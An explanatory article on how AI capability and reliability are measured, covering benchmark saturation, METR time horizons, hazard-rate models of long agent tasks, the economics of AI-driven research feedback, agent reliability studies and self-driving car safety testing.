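A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Ho and colleagues model a system's score on one as

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. If capability improves by the same amount every year, the score barely moves at first, then climbs quickly and flattens near 100%, which researchers call saturation. A saturated test has no hard questions left, but capability may still be improving as fast as before.

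Saturation can come quickly. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues rated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, well beyond the best models. They warned that such ratings were probably too high, because few models had yet done well on the newest tests. The best score had been about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

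To track progress beyond the range of any single test, Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They linked the benchmarks' difficulty scales using models that had been tested on several of them. They made no assumptions about dates or compute, yet frontier capability rose in a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and reports that its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

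Capability growth may have accelerated. Ho and colleagues found that its rate nearly doubled in about April 2024, several months before reasoning models arrived. But their method isn't reliable on its own, because it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, exponential growth in effective compute produces a straight line. In that case, a hardware slowdown would have a limited effect. Chip supply is growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold a year to that rate while efficiency still tripled, the index would rise by about 10 points a year instead of 14. Ho and colleagues estimate that with no growth in compute, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, instead of 0.55. Both calculations assume that efficiency doesn't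 depend on scale, so the slowdown would be worse if Gundlach and colleagues are right that it does.

### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related fields. One of the shortest, choosing which of four files is a script, took a person three seconds, and the longest took 30 hours.

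To establish how long the tasks take people, the researchers used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. They estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the fitted probability of success is 50%. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is almost twelve doublings in about six years. A line fitted to the logarithms of all the frontier models' horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240.

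The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. If METR had chosen easier tasks, every model's horizon would be longer, but the doubling time might hardly change. The level also depends on whose working time is used to measure task length. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours for a skilled newcomer, which could be a few minutes for someone who knows the project.

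Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as changing conditions or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. METR's tasks are still tidier than most jobs, since a program can score all of them. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% also shortens the time horizon several-fold.

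Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR used a revised set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. It corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of about four months. These differences greatly affect forecasts, as the last column below shows. It gives the time the horizon would take to grow from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours, or one month of full-time work.

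| Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 110 minutes to one month of work |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4× | 3.7 years |
| Four months | 8× | 2.2 years |
| 89 days | 17× | 1.6 years |

METR can no longer say with confidence which rate is right. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and the best models now fail too few. The measure can therefore saturate like any other benchmark until someone builds and times longer tasks.

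### The same progress in different units

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale explains 85% of the variation between models in the logarithm of METR's horizon. Each additional unit on the scale multiplies the horizon by about 40. A rise of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

The table below shows a hypothetical series of models whose capability improves at that constant rate. Effective compute grows by a factor of e^(0.55/0.168), or 26, each year. The benchmark has a slope of 4 and a difficulty equal to the models' capability in year 2.

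| Year | Capability gained | Effective compute | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 minutes | 1% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 26 | 38 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 700 | 4.8 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 18,000 | 37 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 2.20 | 490,000 | 280 hours | 99% |

Every row describes the same model, yet one column is linear, two are exponential and the last is an S-curve. Someone who watched only the benchmark would see a breakthrough in years 2 and 3 and stagnation in year 4.

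A claim that AI capability "grows exponentially" is incomplete without a unit, and the choice between linear and exponential units is partly a convention. The ECI has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say that one model is 10% more capable than another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability as the exponential of the ECI because that suits its equations. By that definition, a 14-point annual rise in the ECI is a 1.2-million-fold increase in capability, although the models are the same whichever unit is used.

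A better test of a unit is whether equal steps in it bring equal economic gains. Time horizon looks promising because employers pay for hours, and a 16-hour task takes 16 times as much labour as a one-hour task, but the value of a longer horizon depends on how much paid work it brings within reach. If tasks of one to two hours make up as much of the economy's work as tasks of two to four hours, and so on up the scale, each doubling opens up the same additional share of work, so an exponentially growing horizon produces a linear gain. If most of the value lies in projects that last for months, the gain is small for years and then arrives quickly. METR didn't design its tasks to show how work is distributed across task lengths, so we can't tell from its results which case applies.

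The revenue of AI developers is a more direct measure of economic value, and Cunningham and colleagues report that it has roughly tripled each year. This growth is exponential but much slower than an eightfold annual rise in the horizon. Revenue excludes the value that customers keep for themselves, and it depends on prices and adoption as well as capability. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence of how much economic output rises when capability does, so neither the index nor the horizon can yet serve as a proxy for economic value.

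### AI research without more hardware

AI systems could also help sustain the curve by finding better training methods. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme case, in which better software makes AI systems better researchers, they improve the software faster, and progress accelerates even if the hardware stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback has to be. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if

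(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

If the product is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless developers keep adding people and chips. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year while research staff and experimental computing also roughly tripled. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, because the ECI rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

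Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and ln 4 / 16 is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only people's work, and salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

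The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on the disputed estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But tenfold efficiency gains and fivefold compute growth would together raise the ECI by 25 points a year, and it has risen by only 14. The thresholds below assume that a given efficiency gain raises capability by less, so that the predicted rise in the ECI matches the actual one.

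| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in training compute per year | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5× | 19% |
| 10× | 5× | 13% |
| Any rate | None | 8% |

The last row matters because Epoch AI thinks training compute grew little in the year before February 2026. In most plausible combinations, the threshold is above the estimated gain, but not by a large margin. The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17% per point, before any adjustment for the share of labour.

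The laboratories' own measurements suggest that the feedback is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions in AI research than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

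None of these figures measures how much faster the models improved. Lines of code and computing time are inputs to research, and the companies reporting them have an incentive to report impressive numbers. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at between 1.4-fold and twofold, well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

Hardware could limit the feedback even if AI systems become excellent researchers, because they would still need chips to test their ideas. Experiments took an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Methods that work best at large scale also need large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until the developer has more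 compute. They suggest that the real limit may be weaker, since researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because compute was growing, and could look for other kinds if that growth stopped.

AI systems are also likely to speed up some AI research tasks much more than others. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast, so automating the tuning of such programs would produce only a temporary burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strongest acceleration in work that a computer can easily check, such as coding and mathematics. Progress there could speed up sharply while AI systems improve more slowly at work that is harder to verify.

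## How errors add up over long tasks

An AI system that rarely makes a mistake in any single step can still fail most long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and any error ruins the whole attempt, the chance of finishing is

P = r^n

If a task has 100 independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Raising that to 99% requires each step to succeed about 99.99% of the time (0.99^(1/100)), so errors have to become 100 times rarer.

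The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that errors go uncorrected. Suppose a check, such as an automated software test, catches 90% of errors and the system then corrects them. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the same 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. Reaching 99% requires a check that catches 99% of errors, or two checks that each catch 90% independently of each other.

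AI systems have become better at recovering from their own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that in 12 of 31 cases, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did this in 2 of 32, though half of its failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it.

### A half-life for AI agents

Most work doesn't divide into equal, countable steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoided this problem by measuring a task's length in the time a skilled person needs for it, as METR does. He then assumed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of the task, given none so far, is always the same. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the chance of completing a task of length t follows the same curve:

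S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50, the 50% time horizon, acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p gives the longest task that meets it:

t = T50 × log₂(1/p)

For 80% success this is 0.32 of the 50% horizon. For 99% it is about 1/69, and for 99.9% about 1/693.

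Requiring another "nine" of reliability, such as 99.9% instead of 99%, therefore shortens the horizon about tenfold. Making up for that takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 doublings of the horizon, or about 23 months at METR's original doubling time of seven months and 13 months at the more recent estimate of four. Going from 50% to 99% success on tasks of a given length takes 6.1 doublings, or about three and a half years at the slower pace and two years at the faster one.

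On these assumptions, a stricter reliability requirement delays progress without slowing its growth. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months at every success rate. Kwa and colleagues' limited data fit this pattern. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost the same doubling time as for the 50% horizon. The researchers couldn't confidently measure horizons at 95% or above, which would take a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors.

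### The gap between 50% and 80%

The constant-hazard formula predicts that 80% horizons are 3.1 times shorter than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found them to be four to six times shorter. The gap looks wider still for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon was a little over one hour, compared with the almost four hours that the formula predicts.

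Some of this gap probably comes from the curve METR fits. Its formula for the horizon at success rate p is

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. A shallower slope puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. AI models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. A steep curve would give these failures a probability near zero, so fitting them makes the curve shallower.

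METR tested the effect by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If Opus 4.6's horizons changed by these maximum amounts, its 80% horizon would be about 0.3 times its 50% horizon, close to Ord's prediction.

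Errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans also widen the gap between models' 50% and 80% horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, but METR considers both figures very uncertain.

The time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI models over part of the range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI models and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. In this range, a small change in the required success rate therefore changes the horizon a lot, which makes an 80% horizon imprecise. It also means that an improvement from 3 to 30 minutes takes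 much less progress than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and when success rates are high, the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. He estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was under a minute, while METR estimated 15 minutes. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this variation because they fit it to every attempt at tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The claim of a tenfold error therefore looks weak, but Moss's and the statistician's estimates still differ by a factor of about 20, even though both allow for varying difficulty.

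### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord's formula assumes that an agent is as likely to fail in the sixtieth minute as in the first. Hamilton (2026) relaxed that assumption by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and this becomes Ord's formula. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower hazard rates overall, but their values of k weren't consistently lower.

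Ord had already noticed that people did better on long tasks than his formula predicted. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour ones. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours (his paper mistakenly gives 6.25%), while a Weibull curve with k = 0.37 gives 22%. After seeing Hamilton's results, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

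A falling hazard makes high reliability harder to reach. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on tasks longer than the horizon and less on shorter ones. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes 3.3/k doublings of the horizon. At k = 0.6, which Ord takes as typical for AI models, that is 5.5 doublings, which would take 39 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 22 months if it doubles every four.

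The evidence doesn't clearly favour the Weibull curve, though. Hamilton found that it fitted better than METR's logistic curve for seven models and worse for seven others. The two curves are nearly the same in the middle of the data but differ at high success rates. The table below shows the longest task an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon could complete at each success rate.

| Required success | Constant hazard | METR's curve, β = 1 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
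|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 1.3 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 7 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 43 seconds | Under 1 second |

The curves give horizons that differ by a factor of about two at an 80% success rate and by a factor of 17 at 99%. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, and METR has 228. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

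### Harder tasks or riskier hours

Even a perfectly measured curve of success rate against task length wouldn't show whether agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, or risk of failure per unit of time, but half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. Moving from very short tasks to one-hour tasks lowers the average success rate from 100% to 71%, a relative loss of 29%. Moving from 8-hour to 9-hour tasks lowers it from 25% to 23%, a relative loss of about 9%. By then almost all the successes are on easy tasks, so the hazard seems to fall even though it is constant within every task.

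Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that any METR curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards or from tasks whose hazards rise. Hamilton's estimates of k therefore describe the whole collection of tasks and can't establish how the hazard changes within a single task.

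Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind. The two-hour run is less risky if the hazard falls, because its second hour is safer than its first, and riskier if the hazard rises. Under Zhao's assumptions, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance of a single success on a task 2^(1/k) times as long, so comparing success rates on repeated runs and longer tasks gives an estimate of k.

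Zhao found no model with a falling hazard in METR's data. In METR's older data release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, was about as likely to succeed at two tasks of equal length as at one task 1.2 times as long. Under a constant hazard, that one task would be twice as long. Results from the newer release were less consistent. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the evidence for a rising hazard was no longer statistically clear for any of the ten frontier models.

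Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. Its method assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one. These are strong assumptions, and the second can't be tested with METR's data because no task appears at several lengths. The apparent rise in hazard could instead mean that difficulty grows faster than the time people need to do the tasks. Zhao's argument about what the curves can't show is much stronger than his evidence that hazards rise.

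*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also reports a rising hazard, based on nine mostly older or small models doing synthetic tasks. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But this average apparently includes steps taken after an agent had already gone wrong, and Mittal reports that agents rarely recovered. Accuracy would then fall even if the hazard were constant. For example, with a 10% chance of a first error at every step and no recovery, 90% of runs are still correct after one step and 35% after ten.

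The study's projections have a related problem. Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and a success rate of 42% for eight-step tasks, but at that reliability the chance of completing all eight steps would be only about 2% (0.61^8). Averaging over tasks with very different reliabilities could produce the higher figure, but then a single average reliability can't describe how success declines as tasks get longer.

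One of Mittal's experiments gives better evidence of rising risk. Agents had to follow hidden chains of links of several lengths. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of attempts with 8 links and 13% with 16. With a constant hazard, its success rate at 16 links would have been 0.87^2, or 76%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, when a constant hazard would have given 45%. The rates appear to come from only about 15 attempts each, and other models showed different patterns, so the result may not apply to newer models or real work. Researchers could settle the question by running the same kind of task many times at several lengths.

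### Work that needs 99% or 99.9%

For jobs that need 99% success, a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can do alone. An agent that can finish 12-hour tasks half the time might reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes if the hazard is constant, or about half a minute if k is 0.6. At a four-month doubling time, the 99% horizon would take about two years to reach 12 hours with a constant hazard, or about three and a half years (10.2 doublings) with k at 0.6. Both forecasts assume that horizons keep growing at the same pace and that the shape of the curve doesn't change.

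AI agents may have no time horizon at all at 99.9% success. One of METR's alternative curves caps success at 99.5%, because research suggests that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If AI agents have a similar cap, no task is short enough for them to meet a 99.9% standard, and longer horizons at lower success rates won't help. Developers would have to make careless errors rarer, or organisations would have to catch them.

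Catching and correcting errors can achieve high reliability much sooner than waiting for agents with longer time horizons, provided the checks are good enough. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, catching 99% of its failures and having someone correct them raises the success rate to 99.9%. If an agent succeeds half the time, the checks must catch 99.8% of failures to reach the same rate.

### When 50% is enough

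An agent that fails half the time can still save money if failures are cheap to spot. Let a be the cost of one attempt and c the cost of checking it, both as fractions of what a person would cost to do the task. If a person takes over whenever the agent fails, the average cost is

a + c + (1 − p)

If a person checks an agent's work and redoes the tasks it fails, the agent saves money only when its attempt and the check together cost less, as a percentage of the cost of having a person do everything, than its success rate. For example, if the attempt costs 5%, checking costs 15% and the agent succeeds 50% of the time, the average total is 70%, a saving of 30%. If checking instead takes 60% as long as doing the work, the total rises to 115%, which is more than having a person do everything.

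Attempts are usually cheap. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. Whether an unreliable agent is worth using therefore often depends on how much work it takes to check its output. Checking is easy when a computer can run tests on a program or verify a mathematical proof, and hard when a reviewer has to repeat the research behind a report.

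Missed failures also add to the cost. Suppose the check in the example misses 10% of failures, so 5% of all results are wrong and go unnoticed. If each of these errors costs ten times as much as doing the task without the agent, the total cost rises from 70% to 115% of that baseline, and the agent is no longer worth using.

Having the agent retry a failed task is an alternative to handing it to a person, but it works less well as tasks get longer. *Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines Ord's original formula with the cost of running agents. With a constant hazard rate, an agent needs an average of 2^(t/T50) attempts per success, where t is the task's length and T50 is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A task of one half-life takes two attempts on average, and a task of five takes 32. The cost of paying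 a person grows only in proportion to the task's length. Halving the price of an attempt therefore adds only one half-life to the length of the longest affordable task, while doubling the agent's half-life doubles that length.

Even this may overstate the value of trying again, because it assumes that attempts are independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates METR's type of curve predicts, this would have happened in only about 60% of sets. A 50% success rate therefore often means that an agent can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Users who learn which tasks an agent does reliably can get much more reliable results than the average suggests, as long as new tasks resemble the ones they have already tried.

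## Why reliability is harder when many conditions vary at once

In real work, new tasks often differ from earlier ones in several ways at once. A driver may meet darkness, rain, roadworks, a broken traffic light or a cyclist, in any mixture. Twenty such conditions, each either present or absent, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all at one a minute would take about two years. If each condition could take three values, there would be about 3.5 billion combinations.

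Every additional two-valued condition doubles the number of combinations to test. If a developer's testing capacity doubled every two years, at the pace of Moore's law, the number of conditions it could test in every combination would grow only linearly, by one every two years.

Most combinations of conditions are rare, but users still encounter them. Suppose each of the 20 conditions takes an unusual value in 1% of cases, independently of the others. In 82% of cases, nothing is unusual. Three or more conditions are unusual in only about 1 case in 1,000, but a service that handles a million cases a day would still have about 1,000 such cases. The 20 conditions can form 1,140 different trios, and any particular trio occurs with no other unusual condition about once in 1.2 million cases. A test can therefore run for a long time without including a combination that later causes a failure.

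### How many trials it takes to prove a low failure rate

As with the steps of a long task, the chance that a system gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)^n, where p is its chance of failing each one. To rule out failure rates above p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to push this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

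| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Even a system that meets the 1-in-10,000 limit will often fail such a test. One that fails on average once in 20,000 trials is twice as reliable as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 95% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 585,000 trials.

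The trials also have to resemble actual use, and the system has to stay the same. An updated model can fail in situations that the old one handled, so strictly speaking it needs a new test, and AI developers replace their leading models every few months.

Fixing failures one at a time is slow when each has a different trigger. In the example above, a 30,000-trial test would include about 30 cases with three or more unusual conditions. If the system fails on a tenth of the 1,140 trios, this adds about 1 in 10,000 to its failure rate, and the test will reveal about three failures. Fixing only those three would leave about 111 trios on which the system still fails, though a developer who finds a shared cause might fix them all.

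### When general learning replaces exhaustive testing

People learn to drive without practising in a million combinations of conditions, because most conditions affect driving in fairly simple ways. If each of 20 conditions, when present, adds a fixed amount to a car's stopping distance, a learner needs to estimate only 21 numbers, a baseline and 20 effects. If every pair of conditions can also interact, the learner needs 190 more, but those 211 numbers are enough to predict the stopping distance in all 1,048,576 combinations.

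Ordinary software often has this kind of simplicity. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failure reports from several kinds of software. Most failures depended on only one or two conditions, and none on more than six. Testers therefore need far fewer tests, because each test covers many pairs of conditions at once. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of values for 20 two-valued conditions.

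Programmers wrote the rules in that software, but nobody has a list of the rules a trained neural network follows, so testers can't easily tell which conditions interact. General learning works best when the training examples show each condition in many contexts and the conditions have the same effects in use as in training. It can fail when a combination of conditions has an effect that the individual conditions don't suggest.

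In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time. It never predicted her path correctly, and its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Pedestrians, bicycles and darkness are all common, but the software failed when they occurred together.

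### Reliability tests of AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how AI agents behave when they repeat a task or when its conditions change. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across repeated runs | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Outcomes and resource use vary widely |
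| Robustness to changed conditions | Tool faults, changed data formats and interfaces, reworded instructions | Faults and formats matter little, but rewording still lowers some models' scores |
| Predictability of failure | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Calibration has improved, but discrimination has not improved consistently |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | Newer models break fewer rules |

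An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The Brier score combines both by averaging the squared gap between confidence and outcome.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as answering questions that require searching the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, introduced tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed data formats.

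Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that accuracy, averaged over both benchmarks, ranged from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest. Overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. In the study's February version, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, as causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* reports. The researchers have since corrected a metric and added newer models, but still find only small reliability gains over 24 months.

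On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 was correct 79.5% of the time and scored 0.89 for reliability, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. The older GPT-5.2 was correct 60.3% of the time and scored 0.81, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. On GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended, the researchers found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in the study, were no more reliable than their predecessors. The study doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

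The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the researchers define reliability. They score outcome consistency on each task as

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails all five scores 1. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has the same overall reliability, 0.82, as one with 76.2%. Predictable failure has some value to users, but this measure doesn't give the chance that an agent will do a job correctly.

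The choice of scale also exaggerates the gap. From the lowest score to the highest, the failure rate fell from 83% to 20%, a factor of about 4, while the distance from perfect reliability fell from 0.31 to 0.13, a factor of 2.4. This difference is much smaller than the sevenfold gap in yearly gains. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper* that extending the linear trend would give perfect reliability within three years, but they don't expect this because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last.

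The tests also changed only one kind of condition at a time. The agent with the best overall score kept all of its accuracy under tool faults, 98% under changed formats and 84% under reworded instructions. If these effects multiply, it would keep 82% with all three changes at once, but it could keep less if the changes worsen each other's effects. The samples are also too small to establish high reliability. Even if an agent succeeded in all 130 runs, five on each τ-bench task, that would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%.

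Rabanser and colleagues found that larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a task. This is stronger evidence than the shallow overall trend that reliability needs separate work. But the finding comes from two benchmarks, each run with one set of supporting software, and other software could give different results.

### Self-driving cars

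Self-driving cars impressed observers decades before they could carry passengers without a human driver. In 1995 Navlab 5, a car built at Carnegie Mellon University, steered itself for 98.2% of a roughly 2,850-mile drive across the United States. A person steered for the other 50 miles or so, and researchers controlled the accelerator and brakes. In a desert race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2004, no vehicle got further than eight miles. Five finished a 132-mile course the following year.

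Those events tested a few conditions on one route. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving it would take to prove that such cars were safe. American traffic deaths were running at 1.09 per 100 million miles, so ruling out a higher rate takes

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Reliably showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety by test driving alone before they put the cars into use. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about injuries accumulates much faster.

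Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, started by limiting the conditions its cars had to handle. In 2020 it opened its driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, where roads are wide and rain is rare. If there are 20 conditions, each with two possible values, fixing five of them cuts the number of combinations from about a million to 32,768. Waymo could then relax its limits a few at a time as it gathered evidence.

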